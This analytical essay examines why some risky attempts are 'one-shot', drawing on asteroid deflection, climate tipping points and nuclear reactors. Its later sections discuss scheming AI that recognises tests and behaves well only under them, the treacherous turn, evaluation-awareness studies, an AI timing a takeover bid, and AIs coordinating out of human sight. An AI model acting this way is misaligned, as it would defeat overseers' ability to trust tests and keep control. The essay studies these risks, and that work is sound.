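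People can save time by starting to respond before they are sure a response is needed. In one example plan, work on an impactor starts in late 2025, when the chance that anyone will need it is only 4 per cent. The impactor leaves in April 2030 and arrives in August 2032, with a backup launch in April 2032. If the first rocket exploded at launch, engineers would have two years to find out why. But if the spacecraft reached the asteroid and missed, the last launch date would already have passed, so engineers could not use what they learned to try again. The researchers also suggest including points at which people could cancel the project or give the spacecraft another job.

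In this case nobody had to decide, because observations by the James Webb Space Telescope settled the question more than two years earlier than most people had expected. According to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026), astronomers found two brief opportunities in February 2026 when the telescope might be able to see the asteroid. It did, and the new measurements showed that 2024 YR4 will miss the Moon, by 21,200 kilometres according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* (2026).

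### Damage that nobody can see

If leaking vapours did destroy Mars Observer, the problem developed slowly but went undetected until the explosion, which left no time to respond. A sensor in the right place might not have been enough to save the probe, since engineers would also have needed a way to remove the vapours. Yudkowsky remarks that the probe "didn't teleport to Mars, yet was still lost", and uses it to argue against the idea that gradual processes are safe.

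Damage that grows by doubling is especially easy to notice too late. Suppose it starts at about a thousandth of the fatal level and doubles every month, so that it becomes fatal after ten months. An instrument that detects damage at half the fatal level gives one month's warning, and one 16 times as sensitive gives five. If the damage instead grew by the same amount each month and still became fatal after ten months, the first instrument would give five months' warning.

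Old records can sometimes reveal an onset that everyone missed at the time. In late 2004 astronomers estimated an almost 3 per cent chance that the asteroid Apophis, about 375 metres wide, would hit the Earth 25 years later. Micheli and colleagues recount that the alarm lasted only a few days, because archived images of the asteroid from three months before its discovery ruled out the impact. The earliest archived trace of the asteroid 2024 YR4 was a single faint streak from only two days before its discovery. Mars Observer's controllers had no such record to search, because no instrument had measured the vapours.

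### Sudden failures and final ones

Suddenness is not enough to make an attempt critical, because people may be able to try again after a failure they had no time to correct. The Soviet N-1 Moon rockets blew up too quickly for anyone to save them, but after each of the first three explosions the engineers could launch another. The inequality shows whether people can stop a failure that has already begun, but whether they can try again depends on what the failure destroys.

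It isn't necessary either. The shield would be critical even if people had a century to build it. Working faster probably wouldn't have saved Viking 1 once its controllers had lost contact.

Suddenness can make an attempt critical. If a failure would kill everyone unless somebody stopped it, and a remedy would work if it came in time, then *q*, the chance that a failure is final, is the chance that detection and response take too long. Suppose they will take between four and eight years, with every length equally likely. If the point of no return comes after seven years, *q* is 25 per cent. If it comes after five, *q* is 75 per cent, and the attempt is critical. Detecting the failure two years sooner would then lower *q* to 25 per cent, just as delaying the point of no return by two years would. If the point of no return comes in less than four years, *q* is 100 per cent, and a more sudden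 failure would make no difference.

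## Thresholds and phase transitions

Matthew's second candidate for the meaning of "one-shot" is a *discrete phase transition*, in which a small change in a cause moves a system into a very different state. For example, a canoeist who leans slightly too far ends up in the water, and sitting up straight again doesn't right the canoe. Such a transition could make a problem one-shot in two ways. What people learn before the threshold may not hold well beyond it, so the attempt that crosses it is highly novel. The system may also stay in its new state when the cause goes away, which could make a failure final.

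### A system with two resting states

The standard model of tipping is a single equation,

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³ + *h*.

Here *x* is the state of the system, such as how far an icy region has melted, and *h* is the outside pressure on it, such as warmth. The system rests wherever the right-hand side is zero, which for *h* = 0 is at *x* = −1, 0 and 1. The two outer states are stable, meaning the system returns to them after a small push. The middle state is unstable, so a system just below 0 moves to −1 and one just above 0 moves to 1.

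Suppose the system starts at −1 and *h* slowly rises from 0. The low resting state rises to −0.88 at *h* = 0.2 and to −0.63 at *h* = 0.38, while the hilltop moves down towards it. They meet and vanish where the slope of *x* − *x*³, which is 1 − 3*x*², equals zero. This gives *x* = −1/√3 (about −0.577) and *h* = 2/(3√3) (about 0.385). Beyond that only the high state remains, so at *h* = 0.39 the system climbs to 1.16. The last 0.01 of pressure therefore moves the system by 1.79, compared with 0.37 for the first 0.38.

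Reducing *h* to 0.38 again doesn't bring the system back, because the high state still exists at that value. At *h* = 0 the system now rests at 1, whereas it rested at −1 before it tipped. The high state disappears only when *h* falls below about −0.385, and the system then drops to about −1.16. A system shows hysteresis when, as here, it tips into a new state and does not return once the cause is reduced to its former level.

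A threshold can exist without hysteresis. In the equation d*x*/d*t* = *hx* − *x*², where *x* is never negative, a small population dies out if *h* is below zero and grows toward *h* if *h* is above zero. If *h* then falls back below zero, the population dies out. Similarly, ice melts at 0°C, and water normally refreezes at or slightly below that temperature.

Even with hysteresis, a system that has crossed a threshold can still recover for a while. If *h* jumps from 0.38 to 0.4 in the first equation, the system takes about 12 units of time to climb to 0. If *h* returns to zero before then, the system falls back to −1. If *h* jumps to 0.5 instead, the climb takes only about three units.

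### Evidence from the safe side

Someone who measured the resting state at *h* = 0 and *h* = 0.2 and drew a straight line through the results would expect −0.76 at *h* = 0.4. The true value is 1.16. Closer measurements would show that the relationship is curved, but they would need a good idea of the equation to foresee the jump.

A record of safe steps can mean that the next step is more dangerous. Suppose people know that a threshold lies within the next ten steps and is equally likely to be in any of them. The first step has a one-in-ten chance of crossing it. After five safe steps, the chance for the next one is one in five, and after eight it is one in two. The earlier formula for repeated successes gives the opposite trend, with the chance of failure falling to one in ten after eight successes. The risk rises here because each step covers new ground, so each safe step leaves fewer places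 where the threshold could be.

### Many attempts at the climate

Commenters on *Irretrievability* disagreed about whether global warming has thresholds that matter. One saw no single turning point and described the curve from human actions to temperature to doom as "very smooth". Another thought warming was generally hard to reverse and called it an ongoing problem with "no save points".

The first commenter is roughly right about temperature. Warming is nearly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, at about 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. At 40 billion tonnes a year, the planet warms by a tenth of a degree every five or six years, so governments can try a policy, see how it affects emissions and try another. Each failed policy leaves the planet warmer, but the next one can still work.

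Individual parts of the climate may respond much less smoothly. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* estimates their thresholds in degrees of warming above the pre-industrial level. The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* rates how confident researchers are that each system can tip at all. In the table, the subpolar gyre is a circulating current in the North Atlantic, and the AMOC (Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation) is the larger system of currents that carries warm water north.

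| System | Estimated threshold | Confidence that it can tip |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2°C | High, locally and in regional clusters |
| Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets | About 1.5°C | High |
| Permafrost on land | About 1.5°C | Medium, in some regions |
| Subpolar gyre | About 1.5°C | Medium |
| Mountain glaciers | About 2.0°C | Medium, in some regions |
| Boreal forests (dieback) | About 2.0°C | Medium regionally, low for a continent |
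| AMOC | About 2.0°C | Medium |
| Arctic summer sea ice | None given | High confidence that it does *not* tip |

These are central estimates with wide uncertainty ranges, and both ice sheets may have been at risk since warming reached about 1°C. It is now about 1.4°C, which is above the central estimate for coral reefs.

Because of hysteresis, the loss of an ice sheet is harder to reverse than the loss of summer sea ice. As an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which melts it faster. Once it has gone, the bare ground is so low and warm that the climate would have to become colder than it was when the melting began for a new ice sheet to form. Summer sea ice doesn't have this feedback. It can shrink dramatically as the Arctic warms, but it would grow back if the Arctic cooled.

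News reports described the reefs' decline as irreversible. Science News' *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* (2025) reported that all warm-water reefs were virtually certain to pass a point of no return even if warming stayed within 1.5°C. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025), extensive reefs will be lost "unless global warming is reversed". If reversing the warming would save them, they haven't yet passed the point of no return in the sense that matters here. In the model, a system that has crossed its threshold may still recover if the pressure drops soon enough. The University of Exeter report calls such reversibility "fleeting". Ice sheets respond slowly and can tolerate a temporary overshoot, but fast systems may not survive even a short one.

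None of these changes alone would plausibly kill everyone. A lost ice sheet could not be recovered, and perhaps neither could island states that the sea made uninhabitable, but other people could still try to save the next system. That might be harder, because most of the twenty interactions between tipping systems that researchers have assessed make the affected system less stable. The AMOC is involved in 45 per cent of them. If one collapse regularly triggered the next, people might have close to one chance to stop the damage instead of several, though direct evidence of such cascades is scarce.

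A remedy for warming could be more of a one-shot problem than the warming itself. One proposal is to cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Starting gradually would allow people to test and adjust, whereas waiting until the AMOC seemed about to collapse would leave little time for either. If the particles cooled the globe but a weakened AMOC failed to recover, the region around the North Atlantic could become much too cold. The University of Exeter report recommends a moratorium on using the method and on large experiments, partly because some of the method's risks will show up only after deployment.

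### Could the Earth become another Venus?

The commenter who worried about methane had a much worse outcome in mind, a runaway greenhouse effect that would make the planet like Venus, and that would certainly be final. A runaway greenhouse begins when a planet absorbs more sunlight than its atmosphere can radiate away as heat. Warmer oceans put more water vapour into the air, which traps heat. Eventually the air holds so much vapour that further warming of the surface no longer increases the heat escaping to space, and the temperature keeps rising until the oceans have boiled away.

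Estimates put the limit on outgoing heat at 280 watts per square metre or somewhat more, while the Earth absorbs about 240. A warmer Earth would absorb more sunlight because it would have less ice and moister air, and clouds are hard to predict, so this gap doesn't rule out a runaway greenhouse. But researchers who have done the calculation generally conclude that human emissions probably couldn't start one. Some 50 million years ago, the Earth was roughly 10°C warmer than in preindustrial times and still kept its oceans.

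Methane also breaks down in the air within about a decade, so a slow release can't accumulate as carbon dioxide does. Researchers have medium confidence that permafrost, on land or under the sea, has no single global tipping point. The irretrievable outcome seems very unlikely, and most of the climate problem lies outside it. People therefore get many attempts at the problem as a whole, though some may be the last chance to save a particular reef or ice sheet.

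### The first nuclear chain reaction

Nuclear reactors have a sharp threshold that people cross on purpose. When an atom of uranium splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the one before. Below *k* = 1 the chain reaction dies out, at 1 it sustains itself, and above 1 it grows. (Physicists say that a reactor at *k* = 1 is "critical", but this has nothing to do with critical attempts.)

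Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago first crossed this threshold on 2 December 1942, with a stack of graphite and uranium called Chicago Pile-1. They let *k* reach about 1.0006 and the power reach about half a watt. After a few minutes Fermi ordered the control rods back in. The threshold had no hysteresis, so the reaction died out once *k* fell back below 1.

A reaction that multiplies by 1.0006 may sound slow, but in a graphite pile most neutrons cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. If all of them did, the power would double every 1.2 seconds, and half a watt would become more than 30 megawatts in half a minute. What prevented this was that about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, from fragments of split atoms that take about 13 seconds on average to release them. These delayed neutrons raise the average time between generations to

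0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.085 seconds.

The power then doubles roughly every 100 seconds and grows by only about a quarter in half a minute, which leaves plenty of time to move a rod by hand.

Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it can't sustain itself without them. Above about *k* = 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain it, and the power can double in a fraction of a second. Chicago Pile-1 therefore had a safe threshold and a dangerous one, and Fermi went less than a tenth of the way from the first to the second. He knew there was a gap between them because physicists had discovered delayed neutrons in 1939.

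Fermi also had unusually good evidence from below the threshold. A neutron from an outside source starts a chain that contains 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons on average, which is 10 at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. As the pile grew, the team plotted the inverse of the neutron count and extended the line to zero to estimate how many layers they would need. They had also measured more than a dozen smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. They had never crossed the threshold before, but theory connected the crossing closely to what they had already observed. A serious accident in central Chicago would have been dreadful, but physicists elsewhere could have built another pile.

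### A threshold inside familiar territory

By 1986 operators had taken reactors of the Chernobyl type past *k* = 1 many times. The first such reactor had started in 1973, and Chernobyl's fourth reactor had run since late 1983. On 26 April 1986 its operators were preparing a safety test planned for at least 700 megawatts of heat. The power fell almost to zero, and they could raise it only to about 200 megawatts, or about 6 per cent of full power. They had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep the reaction going.

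In this design the graphite kept the reaction going while the cooling water absorbed some of the neutrons. When water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, so *k* rose and the reactor produced more heat and more steam. Other effects outweighed this one at high power but not at low power. If all the water had boiled, *k* could have risen by several times the gap between the safe threshold and the dangerous one.

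The emergency shutdown made things worse. The control rods had graphite sections beneath them. When the rods started down from the top, the graphite pushed water out of the lower core and briefly raised *k* there. Full insertion took about 18 seconds, but the power surged within a few. A commenter under *Irretrievability* compared the reactor to an electric car that might blow up if the driver brakes while the battery is in a narrow, uncommon range of voltages. Years of ordinary driving would not reveal the fault.

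Nearly all of the reactor's record came from conditions in which the danger was absent. In the earlier model, those runs should get a low weight *w* as evidence about a test at low power with the rods out, even though the reactor was the same. More relevant evidence came from Ignalina in Lithuania, where engineers starting up a similar reactor had noticed the effect of the graphite in 1983, but nobody had corrected the design. Yudkowsky uses Chernobyl as an example, and considers the change from ordinary operation to the safety test small compared with the change from today's AI to superintelligence.

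The explosion destroyed the reactor. Engineers then changed the fuel and control rods in Chernobyl's three remaining reactors, which resumed operation. The last one ran until 2000.

In Chicago and at Chernobyl, whether a run was the first mattered less than whether the people in charge understood where the dangerous threshold was and could stay away from it. People crossed a famous threshold safely on the first run in Chicago, while operators at Chernobyl crossed an obscure one disastrously after years of operation.

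### Slower recovery as a warning

Some systems show signs that a threshold is near. In the tipping model, the system takes longer to return to rest after a small push as the valley gets shallower. The recovery time, defined as the time a small disturbance takes to shrink to 37 per cent of its size, is 1/(3*x*² − 1), where *x* is the low resting state.

| Pressure *h* | Resting state | Recovery time | Push that would tip the system |
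|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 5.3 | 0.11 |

The resting state changes only moderately, but the recovery time grows tenfold. Measuring this usually doesn't require a deliberate push, because random disturbances already push the system. As recovery slows, the fluctuations get larger, and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. With one measurement per unit of time, the correlation between neighbouring measurements rises from 0.14 at *h* = 0 to 0.83 at *h* = 0.38. Fermi's growing neutron counts were a similar sign, since chains of neutrons last longer as *k* approaches 1.

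Slowing recovery is most useful as a warning when the pressure rises slowly and the disturbances are small. A marine heatwave can push a stressed reef into a degraded state even while its healthy state is still stable, and the average conditions may have given little sign of the danger. A fast change can also tip a system that would have survived the same change made slowly. The AMOC appears to be sensitive to how fast the Earth warms as well as to how much. In both cases, the system can cross a threshold before its recovery time has grown much.

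False alarms also happen. Fluctuations may grow because the weather has become more variable, or because older instruments were less accurate. Recovery can also slow down in a system that has no threshold ahead, or whose threshold people could easily cross back over. Suppose a test detects 80 per cent of systems that are about to tip, but also raises an alarm for 20 per cent of those that aren't. If one system in ten is about to tip, only 31 per cent of the alarms are correct. If the test raises no alarm, the chance that the system is about to tip falls from 10 per cent to about 3, but the test still misses one in five of the systems that are about to tip.

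The University of Exeter report warns that it may be impossible to detect a tipping point in time for an emergency response. It adds that nobody knows whether people would notice the AMOC tipping soon enough for reflective particles to help. Researchers have too few models and observations to say how likely the AMOC is to tip on the present course, so nobody can plan a series of attempts around the date of its collapse.

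### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A threshold isn't enough to make a problem one-shot, as Chicago Pile-1 shows, and neither is a threshold with hysteresis. People who fail to save a reef that won't grow back can still try to save other reefs. Hysteresis makes an attempt critical only if the new state deprives people of something they would need to try again. It can then raise *q* a good deal, because reversing the original mistake no longer repairs the damage.

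A threshold isn't necessary either, at least if the word means a point where a system starts to behave differently. Suppose a spacecraft carries 100 kilograms of fuel, needs 20 to land and uses one for each course correction. After the eightieth correction it has no fuel to spare, and one more will make a landing impossible. That correction uses the same amount of fuel as the others, and the engine works exactly as it did before.

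The last 20 kilograms could also be called a threshold, in the sense that they mark a point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a final failure. Every critical attempt has a threshold in this sense, so people can't tell from its existence whether they will see it coming or whether anything they learned earlier will still hold beyond it.

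## Opponents that adapt, hide or wait

An intelligent opponent might behave differently because somebody is testing it. An ice sheet or a reactor won't, though either can behave unexpectedly beyond a threshold. Matthew listed *adversarial* among the possible meanings of "one-shot", and an opponent could undermine the main use of practice, which is to learn how the real attempt will go.

### An asteroid, a bacterium and an embezzler

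An asteroid is a passive hazard, so ten successful deflections don't make the eleventh asteroid any harder to hit. People may still draw the wrong lessons from the earlier missions, but only because the next asteroid happens to be different.

Bacteria adapt, though they can't plan. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and one in 100 million carries a mutation that protects it against a certain drug. The drug kills nearly all of them and the patient feels better, but about ten bacteria survive and multiply, so a second round of the same drug fails. Doctors can still calculate what to do, because the mutations arise by chance. If one bacterium in 100 million also resists a second drug, and the two mutations are independent, there is only a one-in-ten-million chance that any of the billion resists both drugs given together. This is why doctors have treated tuberculosis with combinations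 of drugs since about 1950.

Some strains of staphylococcus bacteria look vulnerable to the antibiotic clindamycin in a standard laboratory test but become resistant during treatment, because they carry a resistance gene that the test doesn't switch on. Laboratories catch these strains by placing a second antibiotic, which switches the gene on, next to the first, and the bacteria can't notice that the test has changed.

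An accountant who plans to embezzle from a firm can find out when the auditors are coming and keep honest books until they leave. An army can study its enemy's defences and attack somewhere else, as the Germans did with the Maginot Line. A scheming AI, meaning one that hides its real aims until it can pursue them, would be a similar kind of opponent. How such an opponent behaves in a test depends on what it expects to gain from passing.

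Kokotajlo calls this a huge difference between AI alignment and nearly every field of engineering, since rockets and cars don't try to work out whether someone is testing them. He imagines a space capsule whose software contains a variable that is 1 in every test and 0 only when live astronauts are aboard. The variable affects many other calculations, and the engineers can't read the code. Volkswagen built something similar. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the company had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. But the company had planned the deception, and the cars couldn't respond when researchers measured their exhaust on ordinary roads.

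### Ten dollars and a billion

In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky describes a patient thief who repays a ten-dollar loan to get a billion-dollar one. The thief doesn't have to change or get smarter between the two loans, only to consider whether now is a good time to steal.

Simple arithmetic shows how weak the test is. Suppose nobody will lend to the thief again after a theft. Keeping the loan gains the thief ten dollars, while returning it preserves some chance *r* of getting the billion. A thief who cares only about the expected sum will therefore return the money whenever *r* is above one in 100 million.

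If the thief puts *r* at 1 per cent, a loan must exceed 10 million dollars to tempt the thief and reveal anything. That may still be a sensible test, because a lender who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the borrower is a thief would lose about 1 million dollars on average by making the loan, compared with 100 million by handing over the billion untested. But when failure would kill everyone, there may be no stake large enough to tempt the opponent and small enough for people to survive losing.

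The lender could also raise the loans in steps. If each loan is *g* times the last, and the thief puts the chance of another loan at *c*, the thief expects to get more by waiting as long as *c* × *g* is greater than 1. With tenfold steps, a thief who is more than 10 per cent sure of another loan will wait. With steps of 10 per cent, the thief has to be 91 per cent sure to wait, so a lender who might stop at any time would catch more thieves early. But going from ten dollars to a billion would take 194 of these smaller steps instead of eight tenfold ones.

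Yudkowsky's other example is a Greek city-state whose philosophers hope to find a trustworthy dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows they are watching, and that bigger people will hit him if he misbehaves. He will also have a different brain when he grows up, which would be a problem even if he were sincere. Kokotajlo expects something similar with AI, because a system that runs a whole research programme will encounter far more ideas and arguments than it did in testing, and may change its aims as a result. Even a perfect lie detector used during testing would not reveal an aim the system did not yet have.

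### The treacherous turn

The best-known account of an opponent that waits is the "treacherous turn" in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In this scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, but strikes without warning once it is strong enough to get its way. Until then, its developers would see accidents become rarer with each improvement, and they might reasonably conclude that smarter systems are safer.

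Bostrom also described a version without deceit. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful. Once it is capable enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal is the same, but the best way to reach it has changed. Such an AI could pass earlier tests without recognising them as tests, because being helpful was then the best way to reach its goal.

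The deceitful version requires more of the AI, which must have lasting aims, understand that waiting will serve them, and be skilled enough to hide them every time. A system could have the aims and the understanding before it had the skill, and its developers might then catch it. The treacherous turn is therefore one way a good record could mislead people, but Bostrom's argument does not establish how likely it is.

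### What ten passed tests show

How much should people learn from a good record? Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent is untrustworthy. A trustworthy agent passes every test, and an untrustworthy one passes each test with probability *s*. After *n* passes in a row, the chance that the agent is untrustworthy is

0.1*sⁿ* / (0.1*sⁿ* + 0.9).

An untrustworthy agent that passes each test half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests, so ten passes are strong evidence of honesty. But if an untrustworthy agent always passes because it recognises tests, the results can't distinguish it from an honest one.

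| Chance that an untrustworthy agent passes each test | After 1 pass | After 10 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 0.0003% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In practice nobody knows *s*. Suppose that half of all untrustworthy agents are careless and pass half the time, while the other half always recognise tests and pass them. Ten passes then lower the chance that an agent is untrustworthy from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent. Further passes hardly lower it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from agents that recognise tests.

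The outcome also depends on what developers do with agents that fail a test. Suppose every untrustworthy agent starts out careless. If developers scrap each agent that fails one of ten tests, only about 0.01 per cent of those they keep will be untrustworthy. If they instead retrain the agents that fail, and half of these become honest while the other half learn only to recognise the tests, about 5 per cent of the agents will be untrustworthy and pass every time. This resembles the drug that leaves resistant bacteria behind, and it can happen without any agent planning it.

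### Do AI models recognise tests?

They often can when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 pieces of real use, and asked them which were tests. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

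Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, since asking a model about tests may make it look for signs of one. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their examples of real use came from public sources, which may not resemble what any one company's customers do. A set of questions chosen for one family of models could also lower another's score by as much as 0.08, more than half the difference between the best and worst models.

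Researchers can make a test much harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) of the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, simulated ordinary programming work. The models they tested could barely distinguish it from the institute's own real use, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. The models spotted the tests more easily when the simulated work gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because models probably don't yet do such high-stakes work for real. But if models are later given such work for real, they may suspect a test then too, and behave as they did in the tests.

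The institute found no sabotage, but its researchers said they might have missed a model that would commit sabotage only when it was very confident of not being caught, or when some other trigger appeared. This possibility makes it less reassuring that models recognise tests imperfectly. If an untrustworthy agent recognised 45 per cent of tests at random and passed half of the others, ten passes would still lower the chance that the agent was untrustworthy from 10 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. But if it behaved well whenever it was in doubt, it could pass nearly every test without being good at recognising them, although it would then also behave well in much of its real use.

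Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting how often they mention being tested is a poor substitute for asking them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3 per cent of cases, down from 11.0 per cent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests, and treats their frequency as a lower limit on awareness.

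Donnelly and colleagues tested whether people could detect from a model's internal activity that it had silently recognized a test. They trained an open model to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it took a question for a test, and to leave any mention of this out of its written reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. They studied only one artificially trained model, but they considered it an easy case because the model relied on conspicuous clues.

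A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, and experiments on this have given mixed results. In some, strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of tests changed how safely it behaved, but the direction of the change varied between models. In others, adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers.

The difficulty is clearest when a model does very well. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Astra also mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol did, which makes it hard to know whether Astra is safe or just knew it was being tested.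 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that seeing no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The result is good evidence that Astra isn't careless in the way Sol was, but much weaker evidence that a model able to recognise tests would behave as well outside them.

### A usurper may also have only one chance

A commenter under *Irretrievability* asked whether an AI that tried to take over would face a one-shot problem of its own. If having only one chance makes people unlikely to succeed, the AI's first attempt would probably fail too.

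Byrnes answered by repeating his point about war, in which both sides have one chance and one of them can still win. When two opponents fight to a decision, one side's failure is the other's success, so they can't both fail. Knowing that a fight is critical for both sides therefore says little about who will win it. (They can also reach a stalemate, as the commenter pointed out, and both lose by it.)

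Another reader thought the two sides would be too unequal for the symmetry to hold. An adult who gets only one game of chess against a baby doesn't have much of a problem. The commenter replied that a chess player can work out the game in advance, but nobody can do this with human society because it is complicated and often irrational. The first AI to attempt a takeover would have no experimental data on how people react to one. This seems a fair reply for an AI not far above human ability. Its plan would also be highly novel, and what it learned from practice or simulation might not apply to the real attempt.

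If an AI's early attempts to take over fail, people may learn from them. One participant guessed that an AI would get between 10 and 1,000 tries, and that people would also get several if they handled the situation well. But a failed attempt doesn't always prevent later ones. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte tried to seize power in France in 1836 and again in 1840, and failed badly both times. The French elected him president in 1848, and in 1851 he overthrew the constitution. Byrnes was very sceptical that a failed AI takeover would lead people to take lasting precautions. Others pointed out that people might not notice a failed attempt, or that it might kill everyone and still fail because the AI could not keep itself running afterwards.

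The commenter who raised the objection also worried that a few clumsy failures might make the danger look ridiculous while teaching later systems how to succeed. The risk therefore depends a good deal on which side learns more. Suppose the first attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance because people improve their defences, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 9 per cent. If nobody learns, it is 23 per cent. If each failure raises the next attempt's chance by half, it is 52 per cent.

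People may also get no warning, because a patient usurper would not make a bid that was likely to fail. How long it waits depends on how risky waiting is. Suppose its chance of success starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points a year, but each year there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody exposes or replaces it. Its best time to strike is then after four or five years, when its bid has a 40 to 50 per cent chance of success. If the yearly risk is only 5 per cent, it does best to wait ten years, when a bid is certain to succeed if it is still in place. Early failures are therefore most likely to come from usurpers that are in a hurry or misjudge their chances, so the absence of such failures is poor evidence that no usurper is waiting.

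### What an opponent adds

An intelligent opponent is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a problem one-shot. Police have always faced intelligent opponents, such as burglars who study locks and fraudsters who study audits, but when the police fail, they can investigate the crime and try again. The Mars Observer spacecraft had no opponent, but nobody could repair it.

An opponent mainly reduces transfer, so past successes get a lower weight *w* in the earlier model. The reduction is hard to estimate because it depends on what the opponent knows and wants. An opponent can also raise *q*, the chance that a failure is final, by attacking whatever people would use to correct their mistakes. The commenter who described one-shot problems in terms of control theory thought that a strategic opponent took them beyond the theory's classical methods, since an AI might act faster than people could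 respond, hide how far things had drifted and interfere with the corrections.

A passive hazard doesn't behave differently because a failure would be unrecoverable, so a harmless asteroid is good practice for a deadly one. An opponent that reasons about when to act may behave well in every attempt where people could recover from failure, and differently in the one where they couldn't. With such an opponent, the fact that an attempt is critical is a reason to expect earlier attempts to be a poor guide to it.

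## AI takeover as a first-try problem

The phrase "first critical try" caught on because of the fear that people will build an AI able to take over the world before they know whether it will. In the simplest version, humanity builds its first general AI, and everyone dies if that system is misaligned. This already looks wrong, because companies have built many fairly general systems that could not have overpowered humanity. One critic added that if the "first try" means the last system people build before they lose control, it is really a last try. It might not even be humanity's own try, since earlier AI systems would have done much of the work.

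The philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on the moment when an AI, or a set of AIs, first has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. This doesn't have to be the first general AI. Before that moment, a hostile AI may do a great deal of harm, but people can stop it and learn from what happened. Afterwards, their survival depends on what the AIs choose to do. Running AIs with such an advantage is a critical attempt because, if they use it, nobody will be able to try again.

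Carlsmith warns that people may not know when they reach this point. They may pass it safely if the AIs' aims turn out to be harmless. Whether the AIs have an advantage is a separate question from how likely they are to use it.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage by how many AIs it takes to disempower humanity and whether they have to work together.

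| Kind | What would be enough for a takeover | What disaster requires | How people might prevent the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI, without help from any other | That AI tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single AI |
| Coordination | A set of AIs that can arrange to act together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and cut off the means of coordinating |
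| Short-term correlation | A set of AIs that all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | All of them do so within that period | Probably the hardest to prevent, since cutting off communication is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a long period | All of them do so over that period | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

Whether a single AI could take over depends largely on how far ahead of everyone else it could get, for example by copying or improving itself. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that no new model will get far enough ahead. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he cites the capital a new model needs, its slow improvement during training, and how smooth progress has been so far. Carlsmith is less sure, but thinks people can make such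 an advantage less likely by spreading power widely and improving their defences.

The defences against an AI takeover may themselves be AIs. To stop a superintelligent hacker, people may need a superintelligent security system, and to supervise an AI whose work they can't understand, they may need another AI that can. If Agents B, C and D are the only things preventing Agent A from taking over, all four together could probably do it. They would still have to coordinate, which might require channels that people don't monitor. People could depend less on such agents by using AI tools that don't pursue goals, or technologies that favour the defender. Carlsmith nevertheless expects some set of AIs to get a coordination advantage eventually if development continues unabated. Yudkowsky says in *Irretrievability* that superintelligences nobody knew how to align would negotiate a deal among themselves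 and would have no reason to leave the Earth to humans.

People already live with something like a coordination advantage. No general can seize a country alone, but in many countries the army could if every soldier agreed. Civilians can feel safe partly because most soldiers don't want a coup, and partly because a plotter can't easily find out who would join one. Carlsmith suggests asking how much of this security depends on people's motives and how much on other obstacles, and whether those obstacles would also hold back AIs.

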